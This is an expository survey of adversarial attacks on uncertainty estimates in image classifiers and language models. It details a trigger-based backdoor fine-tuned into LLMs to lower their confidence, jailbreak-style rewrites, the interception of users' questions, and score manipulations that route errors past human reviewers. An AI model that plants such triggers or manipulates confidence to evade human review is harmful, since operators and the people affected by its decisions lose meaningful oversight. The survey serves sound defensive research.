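*On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack that makes a model confident about inputs it would otherwise reject. The attack targeted a deep ensemble and three single-network methods, DUQ, DUE and SNGP. DUE and SNGP place a Gaussian process on top of a network's features so that uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

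One test used SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, as the unfamiliar data, with a confidence threshold of 0.9. After the attack, the ensemble still rejected 43% of the images according to one of the paper's tables and 39% according to another, so it accepted more than half of them in either case.

An attacker can hide unfamiliar inputs even from a method that measures distance from the training data, because changing the pixels can also move the features closer to that data, as in Ledda and colleagues' attack on DUQ.

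### Poisoning the training data

An attacker who can contribute training data does not need to alter the input. In a clean-label poisoning attack, the added examples have correct labels, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack.

In *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) use poisoned training data to create a false region of high confidence around one chosen unfamiliar input. The trained model then accepts that input, and its overall performance does not suffer. They report that the attack easily corrupted leading uncertainty methods on image datasets and on a COVID-19 misinformation detector.

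The attacker has to choose the target before training, so the method suits someone who wants one particular item accepted. Testing the trained model on familiar data would not reveal the attack, nor would testing it on other unfamiliar inputs unless they fell in the same region as the target.

### Models that predict a distribution over probabilities

Dirichlet-based models try to recognise unfamiliar inputs in a single pass. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The network returns one positive number $\alpha_k$ per class, and the predicted probabilities are

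$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S} \qquad\qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k$$

The total $S$ works like a count of the evidence behind the prediction. With three classes, the outputs (3, 1, 1) and (300, 100, 100) both give class one a probability of 0.6. In the first case the model has little evidence, so the true probabilities could be quite different, while in the second it has a lot of evidence that the input is ambiguous.

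If an attacker changed an unfamiliar input so that every $\alpha_k$ was multiplied by 100, the label, confidence score and predictive entropy would stay the same, but the input would look well supported by evidence.

Kopetzki and colleagues tested four Dirichlet models. PriorNet learns from examples of unfamiliar data, DDNet imitates an ensemble, PostNet estimates how dense the training data is around an input, and EvNet uses none of these methods. They measured uncertainty by differential entropy, which is low when the Dirichlet distribution is concentrated around one list of probabilities. They used label attacks to try to change the predicted class, and uncertainty attacks to raise or lower the differential entropy directly.

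The table shows how well the models told familiar images (CIFAR-10) from unfamiliar ones (house numbers) after uncertainty attacks on the house numbers. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which measures how well the familiar images are placed first when all images are ranked from most to least certain. A perfect ranking scores 100.

| Model | No attack | $L_2$ budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 2.0 |
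|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 40.7 | 23.3 | 19.8 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 30.7 | 19.5 | 15.7 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 57.2 | 20.8 | 15.4 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 46.5 | 34.6 | 23.9 |

With the standard test sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 house numbers, random ranking would score 27.8 and the worst possible ranking 15.4. With a budget of 0.5, three of the four models did worse than chance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget allows an average change of about two brightness steps. With a budget of 2.0, DDNet reached the worst possible score, meaning it ranked practically every house number as more familiar than every CIFAR-10 image.

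Attacks that instead made CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar did similar damage. With a budget of 0.5, the scores fell to between 17.9 and 28.9.

Label attacks also damaged the uncertainty estimates, though they did not target them. Kopetzki and colleagues tried to detect attacked images by their higher uncertainty. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a random ranking would score 50 and the worst possible ranking 30.7. PostNet scored 66.9 with an attack budget of 0.2 but 31.2 with a budget of 4.0, where nearly all the attacked images looked more certain than the clean ones. As in Feinman and colleagues' dropout tests, a strong attack pushes an image so far into the wrong class that it no longer looks uncertain.

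Their results on distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions need more caution. PostNet's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.7 to 7.8 under label attacks with a budget of 0.5. The score appears to treat correct predictions as the positive class, and label attacks leave few of them, so it would have fallen steeply even if the uncertainty estimates had stayed just as informative.

### Training and smoothing Dirichlet models

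Kopetzki and colleagues then retrained the models on altered images and checked them with randomized smoothing. Smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the majority decision. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input within a certain radius can reverse the decision. For the lowest noise level, the table gives the percentage of familiar images with a guaranteed "familiar" decision, then the percentage of unfamiliar images with a guaranteed "unfamiliar" one.

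| Model | Ordinary training | Trained on noisy images | Trained on uncertainty attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2 / 3.7 | 1.5 / 97.5 | 1.1 / 99.2 |
| PostNet | 23.6 / 99.3 | 63.3 / 93.4 | 30.3 / 94.9 |
| DDNet | 63.7 / 27.9 | 68.6 / 86.3 | 37.1 / 81.5 |
| EvNet | 53.2 / 54.9 | 58.9 / 92.9 | 38.6 / 77.9 |

Training on uncertainty attacks mostly replaced one failure with another. PriorNet went from accepting nearly everything to refusing nearly everything. Training on noisy images worked better and improved both numbers for DDNet and EvNet, but not at every noise level. At the highest level, DDNet's guaranteed share of unfamiliar images fell from 77.6% to 45.1%.

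A guarantee can also protect a wrong decision. For the ordinary PostNet, 74.9% of the familiar images had a guaranteed "unfamiliar" decision.

These figures come from the first version of the paper. In the version published in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had only a minor effect and that median smoothing made the models significantly more robust. Median smoothing replaces the uncertainty estimate with its median over many noisy copies of the input, so a few extreme values have little influence.

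*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) proposes an adversarial training method that trains the classifier to make high-entropy predictions on attacked inputs, so that the system rejects them instead of confidently returning a wrong label. This suits systems that can tolerate rejecting some inputs, but it protects less against an attacker who wants the system to reject inputs it would have classified correctly.

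*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training of Dirichlet models can become ineffective, depending on how strongly training penalises evidence for wrong classes. Because the defence depends on choosing that setting well, it needs retesting on every new dataset.

### Prediction sets and their guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and promises that the set contains the true label with a stated probability, such as 90%. This probability is the set's coverage, a different quantity from the coverage of selective prediction. The common version, split conformal prediction, works with any classifier:

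1. Take labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, and record the probability it gives to the true class of each.
2. Sort these values and take the one at position $\alpha(n+1)$ from the bottom as the threshold $q$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ the accepted rate of misses. With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 100th lowest value.
3. For a new input, return every class whose probability is at least $q$.

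The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new input and the 999 examples are equally likely to appear in any order. The new input's true-class probability is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so 10% of the time it falls in the lowest 100 and the set misses the true label. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but the sets are larger.

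An attacker who alters only the new input breaks exchangeability. The threshold still comes from unaltered examples, and the actual coverage becomes

$$P\bigl(p_y(x+\delta) \ge q\bigr)$$

where $y$ is the true class. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) notes that this can fall all the way to zero if the attack drives the true class's probability close to zero.

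### Shrinking, swelling and misdirecting the set

Suppose the threshold is 0.20, there are four classes, and the true label is B. The classifier wrongly ranks A first, but its prediction set contains B. Three attacks leave A on top:

| Attack | A | B | C | D | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | A, B |
| Shrink | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 | A |
| Swell | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 | A, B, C, D |
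| Misdirect | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | A, C |

The shrinking attack makes the system look certain of a wrong answer. The swelling attack keeps the true label in the set but makes the set too large to be useful. The misdirecting attack is the hardest to notice, because it removes the true label from the set without changing the predicted label, the confidence score or the size of the set. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) names the first two kinds of harm.

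If the prediction set always includes the top class, an attack that keeps the predicted labels cannot push coverage below the classifier's accuracy, because every correctly labeled input stays covered. For a ResNet50 that is right on 76% of ImageNet images, coverage could fall from a target of 90% to 76% at worst. Attacks that also change the labels can push it lower.

The limit fails when the threshold $q$ is high. If a classifier is right more often than the promised coverage requires, $q$ can exceed one half. An underconfidence attack that brings the top two classes to a near-tie then pushes both below the threshold, leaving an empty set, which would at least show an operator that something had gone wrong.

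### An attack on the size of the set

To enlarge a set directly, an attacker would seem to need the threshold, which depends on the coverage that the defender has chosen. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by using the score of the true class as the threshold. Their attack, OPSA, maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma\left(\frac{f_k(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)}{T}\right)$$

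where $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$, $\sigma$ is a smooth step function that rises from 0 to 1, and $T$ sets how sharp the step is. The sum roughly counts the classes that score at least as high as the true one. Any set that contains the true label must contain all of these classes too, whatever the threshold.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and mini-ImageNet, Bao and colleagues found that OPSA produced larger prediction sets than the existing attacks they compared it with. They also trained networks against OPSA, using one part of the training data to set the threshold and another to shrink the sets. They report that this training improved resistance to OPSA and other attacks.

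OPSA needs the true label and will usually change the predicted one, so anyone measuring accuracy would notice the attack. While a correct prediction stays correct, no other class can score above the true class, so each other class adds at most one half to the sum. A class that overtakes the true class can add nearly 1. Replacing the true class with the predicted class in the formula, and rejecting steps that change the predicted label, would turn OPSA into an underconfidence attack that pushes all the classes towards a tie and needs no true labels.

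### Poisoning the calibration examples

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* proposes black-box poisoning attacks that change the uncertainty results of chosen examples instead of their labels, and reports that they do this more effectively than traditional poisoning.

An attacker can corrupt the threshold in split conformal prediction by adding examples to the calibration set. Suppose the set has 999 examples and the attacker adds 111 more, and the classifier gives the listed label of each added example a probability of almost zero. The threshold moves from the 100th-lowest listed-label probability to the 111th-lowest, which belongs to one of the added examples. The threshold is then almost zero, so nearly every class enters every prediction set.

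Shrinking the sets takes more effort. If the attacker adds 1,000 easy examples with probabilities near 1, the threshold becomes the 200th lowest of the original values, and coverage on ordinary inputs falls from 90% to 80%. Neither attack changes the classifier or the labels it returns.

### Sets that allow for an attack

Gendler and colleagues introduced the first robust version, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), in 2021. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains how it works. RSCP uses a score $S(x,y)$ that is high when a label fits badly, such as 1 minus its probability, and averages it over random noise $v$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

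$$\tilde{S}(x,y) = \Phi^{-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_v[S(x+v,\,y)]\bigr)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Averaging makes the score change slowly, so an $L_2$ change of size $\epsilon$ can move $\tilde{S}$ by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$. RSCP raises its threshold by that amount, which keeps any label that an attack could have pushed out of the prediction set. If the noise is twice as large as the attacker's budget, a rule that required an average probability of 10% now requires only about 4%, so the prediction sets include more wrong labels.

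The formal guarantee was invalid, as *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) recounts, because it ignored the error in estimating the average over all possible noise from samples. That average can't be computed exactly. The corrected method, RSCP+, accounts for the error but often returns trivial sets, which contain every class. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* replaces smoothing with programs that prove bounds on a network's output, but these handle only simpler networks and small changes to the input.

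Work in 2025 concentrated on cost. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) presents BinCP, which needs about 70 to 110 noisy copies of each input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration example and once to the new input, and bounds the coverage of the whole procedure instead of the score of each input. If the coverage on clean inputs is $\beta$, then after any $L_2$ change of size $r$ it is at least

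$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

To keep 90% coverage under attack, the defender therefore has to calibrate for about 96.3% coverage on clean inputs when $r$ is half of $\sigma$, and about 98.9% when $r$ equals $\sigma$.

RCP1's sets are about as large as those of BinCP. Because RCP1 needs so little compute, a defender can also use a larger and more accurate network, which makes the sets smaller. RCP1 ensures coverage only on average over the noise, which is a weaker guarantee than that of earlier methods, where a label covered on the clean input stays covered after an attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break RCP1's guarantee if the noise is fixed, so the system has to draw new noise that the attacker cannot predict.

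A defender who does not want larger prediction sets can instead calculate how far an attack could lower coverage. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) does this for ordinary conformal prediction, for every attack budget at once. The method is efficient for networks built so that their outputs cannot change faster than a known rate.

These guarantees concern only whether the true label is in the set. They don't stop an attacker from adding wrong labels, and the looser thresholds make that easier.

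*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that training a network to resist attacks, known as adversarial training, makes its prediction sets smaller when inputs are under attack. Part of the argument compares upper bounds on the average set size, and a lower upper bound does not prove that the sets themselves are smaller. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites an experiment in which adversarial training made the sets larger on clean inputs, which does not contradict the claim about attacked inputs.

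### Recalibrating on attacked data

A more direct repair is to calibrate on attacked examples, so that the calibration data resemble the inputs the system will receive. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested this on a language model answering four-option questions, using made-up messages from peers as the attack. Calibrating separately on questions with such messages brought coverage back to 90.0%. On the questions that the attack targeted, coverage rose from 47.4% to 83.9%, still below the promised level.

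The prediction sets grew from an average of 2.4 of the 4 options to 3.1 because the threshold fell from 0.103 to 0.009. Under the paper's rule for when the system may act without a person, it acted on 3.6% of the questions, down from 44.6% without the attack.

The paper also argues that this repair requires the defender to know which inputs are under attack. The attacker withholds that information, and a defender who had it could simply drop those inputs. However, a defender who can imitate the attack could apply the looser threshold to every input, without detecting which ones were attacked. Coverage would then hold for clean inputs as well, but their sets would also grow, and people would have to handle many questions that the system could have answered alone.

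## Can a language model's confidence be corrupted in the same way?

Attackers can corrupt a language model's confidence, but keeping its answers the same, and checking that they are the same, is harder than with an image classifier. The clearest success is a 2024 attack that retrains the model and works on multiple-choice questions. Attacks that only reword the input have also lowered confidence, but they often changed the answers.

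### Three ways to get a confidence score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax to get probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option letters work like an image classifier's class probabilities. The largest is the confidence score, and the prediction is unchanged if the same letter still has the highest probability.

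Many commercial services do not return token probabilities, so users often ask the model to state its confidence, for example as "80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, call this verbal confidence. The model generates this number as text, so on a multiple-choice question it can choose option B and write either 90% or 10% beside it. A softmax classifier, by contrast, changes its label as soon as another class becomes more probable. An attack on a language model leaves the prediction unchanged if the model still chooses the same option or, in free text, gives an answer with the same meaning.

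Users can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, define the confidence of the majority answer $\hat{y}$ among $K$ answers as

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\{y_k = \hat{y}\}$$

With ten answers the score moves in steps of 0.1, and with a single answer it is always 1. An attack can lower this score only by changing some of the individual answers, so the prediction that must stay the same is the most common answer. Suppose eight of ten answers are B. If an attack reduces that to four and spreads the other six evenly over A, C and D, the system still returns B, but its confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

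The majority answer can also change without an attack. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the less likely answer wins a majority of ten samples in about 17% of cases, and the two tie in about 20%. A fair test of an attack on agreement therefore needs a second run on the original question to measure how many answers change by chance.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, make token probabilities harder to interpret. Once the working has reached a conclusion, the final letter can have a probability close to 1, even if a second run would reach a different conclusion. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over all the workings $t$ that lead to it:

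$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t\,:\,f(t) = y} \pi(t \mid x)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the answer at the end of working $t$. Agreement between repeated answers estimates this sum, but the probability the model assigns to the final letter in a single run does not.

### A backdoor in the option probabilities

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built one that lowers a model's confidence without changing its top answer. The attacker needs an openly available model and a way to get other people to use the altered copy, but does not need to know how the developer trained the original.

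They first recorded the model's own answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions and added a trigger to half of the questions. They then continued training the model with a loss that has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(U \,\|\, P\right) - \ln p_k$$

$P$ is the model's list of option probabilities, $U$ gives every option the same probability, and $p_k$ is the probability of the recorded answer. The first part applies only when the trigger is present and measures how far the probabilities are from equal. The second part keeps the recorded answer as the most probable option.

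If both parts of the loss apply to a question with a trigger, the loss is smallest when the recorded answer has probability $(1 + \lambda/K)/(1+\lambda)$, as in the image attack by Cheng and colleagues, where $K$ is now the number of options. With six options and $\lambda = 5$, the recorded answer has a probability of 0.31 and each of the others has 0.14. The entropy is then 1.73, close to the maximum of 1.79, but the recorded answer is still more than twice as likely as any other.

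Zeng and colleagues tested three triggers: a short fixed string, a slight rewording of the line that asks for the answer, and instructions rewritten in the style of Shakespeare. The training questions covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, common sense and dialogue, and the test questions were about summarising documents. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above".

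One success rate was the share of questions on which the attack raised the entropy, and a second was the share whose conformal prediction set grew. The reported rate is the lower of the two. With the fixed string, it was 100% for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and 97.2% for Yi-34B. At 100%, every question's prediction set gained at least one option, but the rate does not measure how many options were added.

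The backdoor also worked outside its training conditions, though less reliably in Mistral-7B. When the prompt asked the models to reason step by step, the success rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral but stayed at 100% for the other three. On four-option medical exam questions, Mistral's rate was 57.2%, while Zeng and colleagues describe the others' rates as notably high.

None of the three defences tested on Mistral stopped the attack. Training the model further on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, so an organisation that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data can't assume that this removes such a backdoor. Deleting words that made the prompt look unnatural lowered the success rate to 98%, and removing the 20% of the model's weights closest to zero lowered it to 76.8%.

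The evidence that the answers stay the same is weaker than the evidence that uncertainty rises, because the success rate does not depend on the answer. Zeng and colleagues checked the answers by comparing accuracy with and without the trigger, but accuracy can stay the same if as many right answers become wrong as wrong answers become right. Counting how many questions kept their original answer would show whether the answers changed.

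Zeng and colleagues tested only attacks that make models less confident. Their method accepts any target in place of $U$, so an attacker could try to train a model to look certain whenever the trigger appears. They limit their claims to multiple-choice questions, pointing out that open-ended writing has no settled measure of uncertainty and that variety there may be a sign of creativity.

### Rewording the prompt to lower stated confidence

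Obadinma and Zhu, who had earlier worked on calibration attacks against image classifiers, attacked the confidence that a model writes down. If $x$ is the original prompt, $\hat{x}$ the altered one and $C$ the stated confidence, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\hat{x}}\ C(\hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, \hat{x}) > \tau$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, and $\tau$ is the lowest similarity allowed. The formula doesn't constrain the answer, so the attack isn't designed to preserve the label.

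The attacker needs only the model's replies. Two of the attacks delete one word at a time to see how much the stated confidence changes, then replace words with synonyms or misspell them, starting with those that matter most. Two simpler attacks make random changes, such as typos or swapped words.

Another attack looks for a single string of words that lowers confidence on many questions. It begins with random strings drawn from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty and measures how much each one lowers the average confidence on a sample of questions. It then combines the best strings, replaces some of their words at random and repeats the process. The search would take about 20,000 calls to the model with four ways of asking for confidence, 20 candidate strings, 20 rounds, ten questions per test and 50 for the first and last measurements. But the attacker can reuse the string indefinitely.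 If it gets into the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, it affects every later user.

Obadinma and Zhu ran their main tests on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and checked the results on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models are now well behind the current ones. The questions came from medical exams, a test of common misconceptions, and a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The researchers used four ways of asking the models for their confidence, one of which averaged the stated confidence over several answers and returned the most common answer.

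The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%. They also changed many answers, including, in the worst case, every answer that had been correct. The results are good evidence that rewording can change a model's stated confidence, but they do not show that an accuracy check would fail to detect the damage.

The changed answers also make it unclear whether an attack has made the model more or less overconfident. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and states an average confidence of 85%. If an attack lowers the confidence to 60% but also lowers accuracy to 40%, the model has become more overconfident, although the attacker set out to lower its confidence. An attacker who wanted to keep the answers could reject every rewording that changes one, much as ACE rejects changes to an image that alter the prediction. This check would take little extra work, because the answer and the confidence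 arrive in the same reply.

### Rewriting questions to change agreement

To correct overconfidence, Biéchy and colleagues used techniques from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They applied these techniques only to harmless questions. Their results matter here because anything that changes how often a model agrees with itself could also help an attacker.

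Their explanation starts with reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour workings that earn a high reward. In their description, the trained model gives working $t$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(t \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(x,t)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $R$ is the reward, and a small $\beta$ means that the training changed the model a lot. Suppose two workings lead to different answers, were equally likely before training, and differ in reward by 1. With $\beta = 0.25$, the better one has a probability of 98%. With $\beta = 1$, it has 73%. Raising $\beta$ therefore lowers confidence but leaves the same answer on top. Biéchy and colleagues argue that some rewrites affect a model as if $\beta$ had been higher, though they concede that their evidence for this is indirect.

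They tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model that OpenAI released in 2026. The questions came from two hard academic tests and a task of guessing the gender of an online post's writer. They collected ten answers to each question, rewriting it each time. One kind of rewrite added random characters, another drew one word as a picture made of text characters, and a third split the question into pieces for the model to put back together.

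Agreement was far too high before any rewriting. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 26% of the time with an ECE of 0.57. Since the models were overconfident at almost every level of agreement, its average agreement must have been about 0.83. When it guessed the gender of writers, about 65% of its wrong answers had an agreement above 0.9, so an attacker who wants wrong answers to look certain would often not need to rewrite anything.

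The two stronger rewrites, the picture and the split question, made the answers more varied, raising their entropy by an average of 48% and 65%. This improved calibration because the models had been overconfident, and ECE fell by 14% and 16%. Biéchy and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy from any of the three rewrites, although accuracy did change on individual tests. For example, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy on one academic test fell from 50% to 43% with the picture rewrite.

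Lower agreement would do harm if the confidence had been justified to begin with. Biéchy and colleagues checked this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that all four models solve about 95% of the time with good calibration. Their rewrites caused no significant damage there, but a comparison method that replaced words in the problem with random dictionary words did:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, 10% of words replaced | ECE, original | ECE, 10% replaced |
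|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 94% | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 93% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 96% | 95% | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.17 |

This is close to the effect of an underconfidence attack. Overconfidence can add at most the error rate to ECE. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate is 0.05, so at least 0.12 of its ECE of 0.17 comes from underconfidence. Most of the majority answers probably also stayed the same. If both runs used the same problems, GPT-5.6 Luna was right both times on at least 91% of them, so its majority answers to those problems didn't change.

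These words were random, and an attacker who chose them carefully might do more damage with fewer changes. But anyone who read the problem would notice that a tenth of its words made no sense. If the test drew new random words for each of the ten answers, as the rewrites did, some of the disagreement came from asking ten different questions, and an attacker who tampers with a question once, before the system asks it ten times, might achieve less. With 20% of the words replaced, accuracy fell to between 69% and 83%, so the damage would no longer be hidden.

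### Wrong answers that leave a trace

Ordinary attacks on factual answers often make the model less certain, which can reveal the attack. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who intercepts an honest user's question, for example through a browser extension, and alters it before it reaches the model. Some services sign the model's replies so that tampering can be detected, but the questions usually have no such protection.

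The attacker either added an instruction to answer wrongly or put a false statement about the subject, or an unrelated fact, before the question. The instruction worked best and produced wrong answers up to about 85% of the time, but the model was highly uncertain when it gave them. Fastowski and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the model's uncertainty levels to tell altered questions from unaltered ones. Its average AUC reached about 0.95 out of 1.

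This detector has the same weakness as the dropout detectors of 2017, because an attacker who also lowered the model's uncertainty would remove the signal the detector uses. An underconfidence attack might trigger the detector even though the answer was still right. The operator would learn that something was wrong with the question, but could easily conclude that the answer was wrong too.

### Raising uncertainty to waste computing time

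Other attackers raise a model's uncertainty to make it write far more than it needs to, which costs the operator money and slows the service for other users. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this to reasoning models by adding 20 tokens before the question. The attackers choose these tokens to make the model begin its reply with a phrase expressing doubt, keep attending to that phrase, and have high entropy at each token it writes.

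The answers do not stay the same. These are the results for the version that uses the model's weights, on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Problems | Average tokens before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7b | GSM8K | 424 | 13,346 | 99.4% | 70.4% |
| R1-7b | MATH-500 | 1,271 | 9,578 | 92.5% | 16.4% |
| QwQ-32b | GSM8K | 991 | 3,298 | 99.5% | 76.3% |
| QwQ-32b | MATH-500 | 3,007 | 5,303 | 94.4% | 61.1% |
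| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 253 | 1,980 | 97.8% | 71.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 390 | 1,893 | 81.3% | 52.0% |

Miao and colleagues explain that accuracy fell mainly because replies reached the length limit before giving a valid final answer. Many of the lost answers were missing rather than wrong, and an operator would notice the missing answers and the longer replies. The attack came closest to leaving accuracy unchanged with QwQ-32b on a third set of problems, where accuracy fell by about three points while replies grew by 75%.

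The entropy in this attack measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, not how confident it is in its answer. A model can be unsure how to phrase the next sentence while being sure of the result.

### Where the comparison with images fails

An attacker can change a pixel by any amount, but can only replace a word with another word. As with links in a graph, if a replacement flips the answer, the attacker cannot make a smaller version of the same change. An attacker who has the model's weights can still use gradients, but only to suggest which tokens to try. Miao and colleagues use the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, run the model on a sample of them and keep the best.

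Text also has no good equivalent of the perturbation budget. With a small enough $\epsilon$, a person can be confident that an altered photograph still shows the same object. A high similarity score between two sentences doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing, because adding the word "not" changes little of the text but reverses its meaning. If a rewording changes the question, a different answer or lower confidence may be correct.

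Rephrasing a question can change its meaning even when the aim is to preserve it. Biéchy and colleagues compared their method with one that asks the model to rephrase each question before answering. On one academic test, rephrasing cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B from 50% to 29% and more than doubled the entropy of its answers. They suspect that the rephrasing altered or weakened the questions. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed at 68% when it rephrased the same test for itself. If all these rephrased questions were treated as equivalent to the originals, the large drop in DeepSeek's confidence would look like a flaw in the model, when the questions had probably changed.

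A backdoor avoids part of this problem because its trigger can be a fixed string unrelated to the question. An attacker can avoid more of it when the model accepts images, by leaving the question unchanged and making small changes to the pixels, as in the attack on vision-language models described earlier.

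## What happens to decisions and to people who rely on the confidence?

A false confidence score does harm when someone acts on it. Under selective prediction, people check only the cases with low scores, so an attacker who changes the scores can choose which mistakes go unchecked. Other systems use the score to set how much computing time each input gets, so a false score wastes time or money.

### A triage example

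In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The 850 cases with the highest confidence scores pass automatically, including 10 errors. The other 150, which is as many as people can review, include the remaining 90 errors. If the reviewers correct every mistake they see, only 10 of the 1,000 final decisions are wrong.

| Attack | Pass automatically | Errors that pass | Go to people | Errors people see | Classifier accuracy |
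|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 10 | 150 | 90 | 90% |
| Raise the scores of wrong answers | 940 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 90% |
| Lower every score | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| Raise 90 wrong answers, lower 90 right ones | 850 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 90% |

The attack that raises confidence in wrong answers increases the error rate among automatic decisions from 1.2% to 10.6%. Reviewers receive only 60 cases, all of which the classifier got right, so it seems to them to have improved. An operator who measured accuracy only on reviewed cases would see it rise from 40% to 100%.

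An attacker who doesn't know which answers are wrong can raise every confidence score. This lets the same 100 errors through, but the reviewers would probably notice that they had nothing left to review.

The underconfidence attack sends all 1,000 cases to human reviewers. If they review 150 at random, they find about 15 errors. The operator can hold back the other 850 decisions or release them with about 85 errors.

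An accuracy monitor shows 90% before and during the attacks. The share of cases sent to human reviewers is a better warning sign, since it falls from 15% to 6% under the overconfidence attack and rises to 100% under the underconfidence attack. But an attacker who raises the confidence of 90 wrong answers and lowers that of 90 right ones keeps this share at 15%. The reviewers then see only correct answers, and all 100 errors pass without review. The operator could discover this by having people check a random sample of the automatic decisions. A sample of 50 would contain 0.6 errors on average before the attack and 5.9 after it.

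### Lenders, hospitals and crowds

Galil and El-Yaniv imagine a company that lends to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the company raises the model's confidence in applicants who will default. The company monitors its model's accuracy and pays a security firm to screen inputs for tampering. Galil and El-Yaniv argue that the attack could get past both defences, because accuracy stays the same and the changes to the inputs are smaller than those needed to change a predicted label. They name a real lender as an example of this kind of business, but the attack is hypothetical.

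Their argument about accuracy is weaker for a lender than for a test set, because a lender learns the outcome only of the loans it grants. If passing automatically means getting a loan, the overconfidence attack in the triage example raises the default rate among those loans from 1.2% to 10.6%. The lender would notice the increase, though perhaps only after losing the money. Galil and El-Yaniv tested their attack on photographs, where tiny changes are easy to hide, whereas a changed income or age in a loan application is a false statement that the lender can check.

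The hospital and crowd-counting cases of Ledda and colleagues are hypothetical too. In the hospital case, a doctor uses a model's uncertainty to decide which tumour outlines need a closer look. An attacker who raises the uncertainty makes the doctor spend time on scans that need no extra attention. Their experiments only lowered uncertainty, so they do not test this.

Their crowd counter estimates the number of people in surveillance video and gives police a range, such as a 95% interval, with each count. In very poor light or extreme weather the range should be wide, and officers would disregard the count. If an attacker narrows the range, officers may believe a count that is far too low, and people could get hurt. Because the program returns a number instead of a label, the attacker would have to change the range without changing the count. Ledda and colleagues tested classification and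 segmentation, so their results don't show how hard that would be.

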